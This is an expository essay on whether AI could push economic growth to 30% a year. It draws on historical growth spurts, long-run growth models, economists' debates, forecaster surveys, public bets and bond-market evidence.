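The boom ended when there were few people left to hire. Growth fell to about 8% in 1944, and GDP shrank slightly in 1945 and by nearly 12% in 1946 as the government cancelled its orders. Income per person grew by about 5% a year from 1940 to 1947.

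Growth in this period looks even faster when measured from the bottom of the Depression. GDP per person grew by more than 9% a year from 1933 to 1943, as fast as in Japan's best decade, but measured from the 1929 peak, the rate was about 4%. A frontier economy can evidently grow very fast for a few years when it has millions of unemployed workers and a government willing to buy almost anything they make. The war is not an example of such growth continuing once everyone has a job.

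### Oil, tax and recovery

Several small countries have grown much faster than any of these. Guyana, with about 800,000 people, began producing oil offshore at the end of 2019. By 2024 its real GDP was more than five times as large, after growing by an average of about 40% a year. As Werker explains, GDP includes the market value of any oil a country extracts. A new oil field therefore raises GDP almost automatically, even if foreign companies supply the equipment and keep much of the profit.

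Guyana's growth was real, but a large economy couldn't grow that fast in the same way. An oil field that multiplies the output of 800,000 people would add a fraction of 1% to the US economy. Guyana also sold its oil to the rest of the world. If every country tried to grow by selling more oil, they would soon run out of buyers.

Ireland's GDP grew by about 25% in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries. Income from those assets then counted as Irish output, although much of the underlying work took place elsewhere. The statistics office later introduced a modified measure of national income to remove most of this distortion. Pritchett and Summers count Ireland among the fast growers for an earlier period, 1987 to 2002, when income per person grew by 6.4% a year.

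The third group is recoveries after wars. Liberia appears on Werker's list for 1992 to 2004, when it was recovering from a catastrophic fall in income. When fighting stops, people can return to their farms and repair roads and power lines, which is far quicker than building them for the first time. A test against the previous peak excludes such recoveries but not the American war boom.

### What Shenzhen adds

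Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, is the most interesting fast-growing place because its growth lasted so long. In 1980, China made it a special economic zone with looser rules for private business and foreign investment. By official figures, its real GDP grew by an average of 20.7% a year from 1980 to 2019. At that rate, the economy doubled every 3.7 years and became about 1,500 times as large.

Much of this growth came from migration. Shenzhen had roughly 300,000 people at the start and well over 13 million at the end, so its population grew by about 10% a year. Output per person therefore also grew by about 10% a year. This was faster than in Japan or in China as a whole, but much closer to their rates than Shenzhen's total growth was. Even this figure is somewhat inflated, because many migrants were of working age and left their children and parents at home.

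No country could have increased its population that quickly through births. Shenzhen grew through migration from the rest of China, where hundreds of millions of people would earn more in a factory than on a farm. Investors from Hong Kong and elsewhere supplied much of the early capital, so the city didn't have to save enough to equip all the newcomers. With workers and capital coming in, its economy grew 20% a year for almost four decades.

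AI systems that could replace workers might loosen the same limit for a whole country, though someone would have to build the chips and power stations to run them. Shenzhen could buy the food, fuel and machinery its growth required from places that were growing more slowly, and sell its goods around the world.

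## Whether past growth rates limit future ones

The historical case against explosive growth is strong. Since 1950, the roughly 30 countries with more than 50 million people have tried central planning, free trade, industrial policy, oil exports and foreign aid. The most successful grew by about 10% a year for two or three decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed. In the United States, income per person has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars and computers. US growth did not speed up even though the cost of computing fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014 (Nordhaus 2017, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*).

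Growth of 30% a year would be three times the best rate any large economy has sustained and about 15 times the usual rate in the most technologically advanced economies. Governments and investors have had strong reasons to want faster growth, so a lack of effort can't explain why no large economy has come close to sustaining 30%.

### A base rate or a ceiling

The record of past growth could be treated as a base rate, which makes 30% growth unlikely, or as a ceiling, which makes it impossible. Counting past cases is enough to establish a base rate, but a ceiling requires a cause that held growth down in the past and will continue to do so. For thousands of years, hardly anyone travelled over land faster than a galloping horse, but that record was no guide to the speed of trains because the limit came from the horse.

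Counting cases doesn't even give a clear base rate. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treats every year as having the same unknown chance of an event. If the event has not happened in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1).

The United States has not had a year of 30% growth in the 154 years since 1870, so the rule gives a 32% chance of at least one such year by 2100. If we count all 12,000 years since the beginning of farming, the chance falls to 0.6%. Neither figure is a serious forecast. The choice between them depends on whether the future will be more like the distant past or the last 150 years, which the rule provides no way to judge.

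### Growth has sped up before

Economic growth has sped up over thousands of years, so treating the highest rate so far as a limit would have been wrong repeatedly. According to Davidson, growth of gross world product (GWP) first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, GWP doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years respectively.

However, this pattern has already failed as a precise guide. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the time had shrunk by the same proportion again, the third would have taken 40 years, and the world economy would have been growing by 30% a year in the 1940s.

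The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted this model to estimates of world output over two million years and used the growth of animal brains as an earlier period for comparison.

| Growth mode | Dominant from | Doubling time | Times faster than the previous mode |
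|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million BCE | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 150 |
| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years | 250 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 140 |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | probably within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140 to 250 |

Hanson's estimates for the start of the next growth mode include 2067, 2075 and 2120. Another method gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, Hanson describes doubling times "measured in days, not years", but says the data only weakly suggest this.

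The extrapolation depends on a growth mode that the world has not yet reached, in which output doubles every 6.3 years, or grows by 11.6% a year. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition to this mode, but gross world product then took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. His alternative model fits the past almost as well and gives industry a more realistic doubling time of 15 years. In that model, output in the next mode could double in anything from about three weeks to four years. Even a four-year doubling time would mean growth of 19% a year, but with so few past transitions, the doubling time of the next mode could be almost anything.

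### More people, more ideas

Hanson's model describes the acceleration without explaining it. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation based on population. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them, because one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another from using it. For most of history, better technology also led to more people rather than richer ones, since extra food kept more children alive. If population rises in proportion to technology, and technology grows at a rate proportional to population, then

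population growth rate = c × population,

where c is a constant. If 5 million people grow in number by 0.03% a year, 50 million grow by 0.3%.

Kremer also tested the idea on five regions that had little or no contact after rising seas separated them around 10,000 BCE: Eurasia and Africa (as one region), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 120. But Davidson points out that population may not be the cause, because Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did.

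### Roodman's curve to infinity

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied a similar idea to world output since 10,000 BCE. David Roodman worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Without its random shocks and a small correction for depreciation, the model is

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B,

where s is a constant. The estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% (2^0.55 = 1.46) and the next doubling takes only 68% as long.

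Output therefore becomes infinite in a finite time. If the latest doubling took 19 years, the next takes 13, then 9, then 6, and so on. These infinitely many future doublings take only 41 years in total, so output would become infinite in 2060. Roodman's central date is earlier, 2047, because growth on the fitted curve is already well above the actual rate. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

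Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, and an earlier forecast of this kind has just failed. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity on November 13, 2026. On that day the world had about 8.3 billion people, and population was growing by less than 1% a year. Roodman notes that growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1968.

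The output curve also fits recent growth poorly. It reaches infinity in 2047, which implies growth of more than 6% in 2019 and between 8% and 9% in 2026, but actual growth in 2019 was about 3%. Roodman also tested whether the model could predict each point from earlier data alone. It underestimated the industrial revolution, as output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of simulations. It overestimated recent growth, as output since 1990 has been unusually low compared with the simulations.

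The model does even worse on income per person. When Roodman (2020) fits it to income per person in France, a stand-in for the economic frontier, income in the typical simulation becomes infinite by 6600 BCE (*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). The model fits total output well mainly because of population growth, which accounted for most economic growth before 1800. This matters because most claims about AI are about output per person.

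Roodman takes the infinity as a sign of instability. Standard growth models produce steady growth largely because economists assume that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates. If output can increase both of them, growth tends to speed up or collapse. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of technology and all other inputs, and its output is the product of the two. It invests enough to add one unit to each for every unit of output. In the first generation, both rise from 1 to 2 and output rises fourfold. In the second, both rise to 6 and output rises ninefold. In the third, both rise to 42 and output rises 49-fold.

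When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up to the model, output rose sharply and then fell to zero. Roodman concludes that growth could explode again, most plausibly through AI, but that the economy could also collapse.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson tried to explain why growth sped up until about 1880 and has been steady since. In his account, more ideas at first led to more output, more output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so higher output no longer meant more people, and growth stopped speeding up.

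AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because an economy could use its output to build more AI systems, as it once used food to support more people. In most of the growth models Davidson examined, growth then accelerates again even though ideas get harder to find.

On this account, income grew at a steady 2% because the number of researchers rose fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, so that rate is neither natural nor permanent. Davidson gives a probability of about 75% that population growth is the ultimate source of the steady growth in income per person. He therefore expects growth to slow during this century as population growth does, unless advanced AI is developed. One difficulty for this explanation is that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, as Roodman notes, while income growth held up. A rising share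 of people working in research and a growing inflow of ideas from abroad could account for that, but neither can rise forever.

In 2021, Davidson gave these probabilities for this century:

- More than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time.
- More than one third that explosive growth follows if it does.
- More than 10% for explosive growth overall.

The last figure is roughly the product of the other two. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected in 2021, so the first figure now looks low. Raising it to 90% and leaving the second at a third would give 30% overall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu, writing two years after Davidson, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

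### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

The ancient figures behind these models are partly guesswork. Roodman uses error margins of 25% in either direction for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. For the earliest dates, output is estimated population times an assumed $400 a year per person. Between the few dates with income estimates, Roodman assumes income rose and fell with population. Average income therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 in these data, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

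Lowering or raising all the old figures in line with their error margins moves the date of infinite output only to 2050 or 2043. But because this changes all the figures in the same direction, it doesn't test whether growth rose gradually or stayed close to zero for thousands of years and then jumped.

Davidson acknowledges that most research on very long-run growth favours a single large change in growth around the industrial revolution. The model's failure to predict nineteenth-century growth supports this view. If growth jumped once because of conditions that cannot recur, the long record gives little reason to expect another jump, but we can't rule one out if we don't know why the first happened.

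Newer work on productivity also suggests that growth changes in jumps. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% after 50 years. The yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and shows that professional forecasts fit it too.

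If this is right, productivity growth slows between jumps, so even an exponential trend is too optimistic as a default. But three jumps in about four centuries suggest that a fourth would not be strange. The evidence does weaken the idea that growth has accelerated smoothly since the Stone Age and is therefore already on its way to 30%.

### Does one tenfold rise make another plausible?

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and considered 30% growth very unlikely. He accepted that growth had sped up enormously but objected to measuring the change as a ratio. If growth rose from 0.3% to 3%, it rose tenfold, and another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%. If it started at 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. If it started at zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case, growth rose by about three percentage points, so there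 is no precedent for the 27-point rise from 3% to 30%.

Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument. Growth had never risen by more than 0.3 points, so 3% would have seemed out of reach, but growth later reached it. Davidson would also count only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which rules out starting from zero. This reply is a good objection to dismissing 30% growth out of hand. But the ratio between past growth rates is no better for forecasting than the difference between them, since nothing in economics makes either one constant.

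Jones's second objection is that such growth would require entirely new equipment and infrastructure, while the owners of the old equipment and the people trained to use it would try to stop the change. Twenty-five years at 30% would make people about 700 times as rich (Jones rounds this to 1,000), whereas average US income today is only about 100 times the minimum a person needs to survive. Automation alone wouldn't be enough. Self-driving cars, for example, save the driver's labour but don't get passengers there any sooner, and more of them could make traffic worse.

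Davidson answered that a large rise in income need not involve unfamiliar products. Some people already consume goods and services worth more than $1 million a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would take a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI could also supply expert medical advice or teaching without much new infrastructure.

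Jones considered this a different argument, because it depends on poor countries catching up. They are poor mainly because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and Davidson had not shown how AI would solve those problems. Another difficulty is that rich people spend a good deal on well-placed land and on other people's time. Robots might replace servants, but they can't provide everyone with well-placed land.

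Jones and Davidson agreed more about how long such growth might last. A century of 30% growth would make people about 250 billion times as rich, which Jones regarded as practically infinite. Jones found a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible, and Davidson agreed that 30% growth becomes less likely the longer it has to continue. Ten years would still make the economy nearly 14 times as large, so much of their disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

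### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that explosive growth was already approaching. In his theory, whether it arrives depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between this information capital and labour is above one, firms shift more and more production towards the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, even very fast progress in computing eventually stops adding to growth.

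*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, describes Nordhaus's typical simulation, which assumes that the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth speeds up even though the pace of innovation doesn't change. It passes 20% a year, which Nordhaus defines as a singularity, when capital receives about 80% of income.

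Nordhaus then checked six signs in US data up to about 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Date on current trend |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | about 2100 |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | – |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes | more than 100 years away |
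| Statistics miss fast productivity growth outside the computer industry | No | – |

These results are good evidence that explosive growth was not already under way. The projected dates are much weaker evidence, because they extend slow trends. Capital's share of income had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate would reach 80% only around 2100. Anthropic's extreme scenario implies a rise from 40% to about 55% by 2030, or more than four points a year, which is nine times as fast as Nordhaus's trend.

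Davidson considered the tests a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years of 2021, but not after that. They may not justify doubt for even that long if AI can take over work quickly, since most of these signs would appear only once it had begun to do so. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same six indicators. It warns that positive results would be consistent with a takeoff but would not prove that one was coming.

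### What held growth down

Whether past growth rates limit future ones depends on why growth was slow. The fastest-growing countries were copying existing technology, moving farmers into factories and raising investment, and the gains from these ran out even in countries that never reached the technological frontier. Their 10% growth rate is a fair guide to how fast a country can catch up using human workers, but it doesn't measure how fast an economy could grow without them.

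Growth in the most advanced economies depended on the supply of people and ideas. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which is sceptical of claims that AI will transform the economy, cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady. If productivity falls because people find the easier ideas first, faster progress would make it fall faster. For better technology alone to raise growth from 2% to 30% a year, technology would have to improve about 13 times as fast, so research effort would have to double every year. No country could train researchers that quickly, but AI developers might be able to add AI researchers at that pace, at least for a while.

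In exceptional cases such as the wartime United States and Shenzhen, growth rose far above normal when workers were plentiful. This also suggests that labour was the main constraint, though a huge military budget in the United States and outside capital in Shenzhen contributed to the growth too.

AI could remove this constraint because, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out, an economy can keep increasing the number of computers per person, but not the number of brains. In the usual models, including Nordhaus's, investment alone can keep raising output per person only if capital easily replaces labour. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) relaxes this condition. In its model, machines learn from the data that production generates and improve at every task, which leads to runaway growth even if labour and capital start as complements. More data alone or more machines alone would produce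 only limited growth.

If AI removes the labour constraint, past growth rates reveal little about the maximum rate. Another constraint, such as energy or construction time, would then limit growth, but no economy has yet grown fast enough to show where that limit is.

If some essential work still needs people, past growth rates remain informative. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses have automated most of their tasks, yet there has been no lasting rise in growth. This is direct evidence about what happens when machines gradually take over most work but not all of it. Past rates still don't set a strict limit, because much faster automation could produce a burst of growth before the remaining tasks held it back.

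### How much the forecast depends on full automation

A simple example shows what the record can and can't change. Consider three views about a large economy growing by 30% a year:

- **Ceiling:** it is impossible, whoever or whatever does the work.
- **Labour limit:** it is possible, but only if machines can do nearly all work.
- **No limit:** it is possible with human workers and the right policies.

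Suppose each view starts with a probability of one third. If either the ceiling or the labour limit is real, no large economy should have grown that fast so far, and none has. If there is no limit, some country should probably have done so. If each of 30 large countries had an independent 10% chance of growing that fast since 1950, the chance that none did would be 0.9^30, or about 4%.

By Bayes' rule, we multiply each view's starting probability by the chance of the observed record under that view, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The ceiling and the labour limit each rise to 49%, and the no-limit view falls to 2%. The no-limit view should fall by less than this, because countries copy one another's policies and so are not 30 independent trials. Adding more countries would not help us choose between the ceiling and the labour limit, because both predict exactly the same past.

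The forecast therefore depends mostly on the chance of full automation. Let a be the probability that machines can do nearly all work well before 2100, and v the probability that this would make 30% growth possible. Even then it might not happen, because of regulation, low saving or a disaster, so suppose it happens 70% of the time. Ignoring the small chance of such growth without full automation,

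probability of 30% growth by 2100 = a × v × 0.7.

| Chance of full automation (a) | v = 10% | v = 50% | v = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6% |
| 30% | 2% | 11% | 17% |
| 60% | 4% | 21% | 34% |
| 90% | 6% | 32% | 50% |

The middle column is close to Davidson's view. At v = 50%, full automation has a 35% chance of leading to explosive growth, so a 30% chance of full automation gives about an 11% chance of explosive growth overall. Two people who agree completely about economic history can still give forecasts that differ ninefold if one thinks full automation has a 10% chance and the other thinks it has a 90% chance.

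To justify the left-hand column, a sceptic needs evidence of a constraint that would remain after machines replaced workers. More years of 2% growth with human workers would not show this. Better evidence could come from an industry that ran almost without people, built most of its own equipment and reinvested its profits. If it still grew by only 5% a year despite strong demand, the case for a ceiling would be much stronger.

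## What forecasters, bets and recent data show

Whether growth reaches 30% a year depends mostly on whether machines will be able to do nearly all work and how much faster the economy would grow if they could. Researchers have asked hundreds of people for forecasts relevant to both questions. A few people have also bet on the outcome, and long-term bond prices may reflect what investors expect.

### What economists expect

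For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for the United States from five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours. Experts earned $100 an hour, but most of the 4,866 invited did not take part, and only two of the economists came from a list of well-known names such as Nobel laureates.

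Respondents first gave their overall forecast for growth. They then gave a separate forecast for each of three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
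- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave a 38.6% probability to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, and the public 18.1%. The next table shows each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth, with the two groups of AI experts combined.

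| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

An overall growth forecast of 2.5% already includes some effect from AI. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth in 2025–29 at 1.9 to 2.1%. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%.

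The probabilities for AI progress now look too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

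But correcting this error would hardly change the growth forecasts. Even if economists became certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only one percentage point, to 3.5%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they expect different economic effects from very capable AI. Disagreement about how fast AI will improve matters less, contrary to what Cunningham had argued.

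### Why rapid progress adds so little

Experts as a whole expect annual growth of about 4% if AI progress is rapid, while in models of full automation the economy can double in a few years. The economists' figures imply that rapid progress would make US output 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. Anthropic's extreme scenario has a larger gain than that by 2030.

Part of the explanation is that the rapid-progress scenario falls short of full automation. AI beats people at most tasks but not all, so the remaining tasks could still limit growth, and respondents had to allow for rules and habits that might delay AI's use. The economists' median forecast for this scenario was also that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% today, with AI causing only about half of the fall.

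The scenario is also vague about cost. AI counts as capable of a task if it is as cheap and reliable as a person, but replacing a worker with an equally expensive machine saves no money. This could explain modest growth around 2030. It is a weaker explanation for the late 2040s, because AI would probably have become much cheaper by then.

The economists most often pointed to slow adoption, but they also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity. Slow adoption can spread a large gain over so many years that growth never becomes very fast. If AI made output four times as large over 50 years, it would add only 2.8% a year.

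The survey could also have missed a boom. Karger and colleagues asked about growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 and drew a straight line between the two forecasts. If the economy grew by 10% a year throughout the 2030s and then slowed to 3.5%, both forecasts could be right, but output in 2050 would be nearly twice as large as the straight line implies. The economists gave little sign in their written reasons that they had such a boom in mind.

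Some forecasters' views differ greatly from the median. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7%, and the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that it would exceed 9.3%. One of the superforecasters, who describes the survey in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050 in answer to a related question. At that rate, the economy would be about 260 times as large by the end of the period.

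### Later surveys

Forecasts from the middle of 2026 are somewhat higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that a panel made in June and July. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Poorer economies would grow by about 6%, not much faster than their 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and prevent poorer ones from catching up the way South Korea and China did.

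In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported another of the institute's results. Roughly four in five respondents in every group thought little about the world would look different by the end of 2030. The question was not about GDP, and the answer is compatible with quite fast growth. An economy that grows by 5% a year is 22% larger after four years, and many people might not notice that change in their daily lives.

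In Anthropic's August 2026 survey, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. They then entered each person's answers into their model to estimate GDP growth, which the survey didn't ask about. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to the start of 2030, and the middle half of results ran from 3% to 10%.

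Most of the spread comes from disagreement about what AI can do and how much it helps. For example, 39% of respondents expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40% said it never would. About 30% thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time.

In the March study, members of the public forecast growth of 2.4% a year for 2025–29. The surveys cover different periods, but that explains only part of the gap. In the median result from Anthropic's survey, GDP at the start of 2030 is 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, which implies average growth of about 3.7% a year over the same five years. People may not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for GDP, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

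### The bet of August 2026

Moll thinks double-digit growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and he has bet money against it. The terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win.

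The bet compares one quarter with the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The bet ends as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter, and the loser's payment rises with consumer prices.

MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Albanie and Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. If p is the probability of such growth, the average gain for each dollar on the fast-growth side is

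4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1.

The average payout is zero when p, the probability of fast growth, is 20%. Someone who cares only about the average payout should therefore back fast growth if they think its probability is above 20%, and bet against it if they think it is below. MacAskill could put the probability at 25% or 90%, and Moll could put it at 15% or 1%. The odds show only that 20% lies between the two sides' estimates. They are not an average of many people's opinions, as the price in a large betting market might be.

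Even the 20% break-even probability assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both outcomes. In a much richer economy, an extra $40,000 may matter less. If a dollar were worth half as much to both sides in the fast-growth case, the break-even probability would rise to one third. The bet also can't measure the chance that AI kills everyone, because there would be no payout in that case.

Anthropic's extreme scenario roughly matches this condition. In it, GDP grows by 16.6% in the year to the start of 2030, or about 16% per person, which would be just enough for MacAskill's side to win. If the supply of capital were less responsive, the same AI would probably produce too little growth, so the optimists could lose even if technology improves as fast as they expect. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* favors Moll's side of the bet but considers both sides sincere.

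### Two earlier bets

Matthew Barnett made two bets in 2023 that world output would grow by more than 30% in a year before 2043, as Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* explains. The economist Bryan Caplan bet $2,000 against Barnett's $500, and Ted Sanders bet $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000. Barnett also wins the bet with Sanders if the world's energy consumption rises by more than 30%, a condition that would avoid some of the problems of measuring GDP.

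The odds are again four to one, but Barnett needs twice the growth rate, in the whole world instead of one country, and has until 2043 instead of 2033. A US boom could easily meet the terms of MacAskill's bet without meeting those of either of Barnett's.

Both of Barnett's bets pay in shares. Caplan used shares in the second bet because $2,000 in cash would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett was right. Paying in shares also changes the break-even probability. If shares were worth three times as much with explosive growth as without it, Barnett would stand to win $12 for each dollar at risk, and the break-even probability in dollars would be about 8%. A dollar would probably be worth less to Barnett if growth were explosive, which would push the figure back up.

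Caplan mainly argues that politics would limit growth, since builders can wait ten years for permits and no AI could persuade every regulator to approve everything at once. Barnett makes the familiar argument that an AI workforce can grow much faster than a human one, unless governments deliberately slow it down. Caplan asks how world output could more than double in a year under present rules, but the bet requires an increase of only 30%.

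### What interest rates might reveal

Few people bet publicly on growth, but anyone who buys a long-term bond takes some view of the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting either explosive growth or human extinction should raise long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation).

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. People who expect to be dead have no reason to. In both cases lenders become scarcer and borrowers must offer them more. In a standard simple model, the real interest rate is

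r = ρ + m + θ × g,

where ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

Suppose impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and everyone expects 2% growth. The real interest rate is then 3%. If everyone became certain that growth would jump to 15% in five years, the rate on a ten-year loan would rise to 9.5%. If they gave the jump only a 20% chance, the rate would rise to 4%. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the rate more, by about 2.2 percentage points.

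Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-protected government bonds. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar relationship using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary differences in growth, so nobody has tested the relationship at growth rates anywhere near 30%.

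Share prices are harder to interpret. Fast growth should raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and human extinction would make them worthless. A boom in AI shares therefore doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth.

Bond yields rose in 2026. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes an official of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) who called the rise an evolving problem. The IMF also expected oil to cost 41% more than in 2025 and world inflation to reach 4.7%, and it warned about growing debt, including borrowing for AI. All of these can raise yields even if investors don't expect faster growth.

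If investors were nearly certain of 15% growth by the early 2030s, ten-year US government bonds would yield about 12% before inflation, far more than they do. Yields are much weaker evidence of whether investors see a smaller chance of such growth. In the example, odds like those in MacAskill's bet raise the real rate by only one point, and higher government debt could have the same effect.

Bond yields may be a poor forecast of AI for several reasons. Most investors may not have thought about explosive growth. The few who have might profit by betting against long-term bonds, but they could lose money for years before others agreed with them. The gains may go to a small group. Office workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. Yields could also rise because companies are borrowing to build data centres, even if those turn out to be worth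 little.

The link also matters for Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which growth rises from 2% to 15.4% but the return on capital, after depreciation, rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not directly connect growth to this return, and that adding a connection could raise the return substantially. If savers demanded a much higher return, companies would find fewer data centres worth building, and GDP would rise by less.

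### Building AI and using it

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. This means it grew about 1.1% in three months, which would add up to 4.3% if it continued for a year. The IMF forecast growth of 2.3% for 2026 as a whole and the same for 2027. Musk predicts about 4% for 2027.

Productivity has not sped up in the same way. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

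AI can raise GDP through companies' spending on data centres and by helping the people who use it produce more. So far, the spending is much easier to see in the figures. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 and would add a similar amount in 2026, when spending would rise by $200 billion. That increase is about 0.65% of GDP, but it adds less than 0.65 points to growth, partly because GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on foreign chips, US GDP rises by only $40 million.

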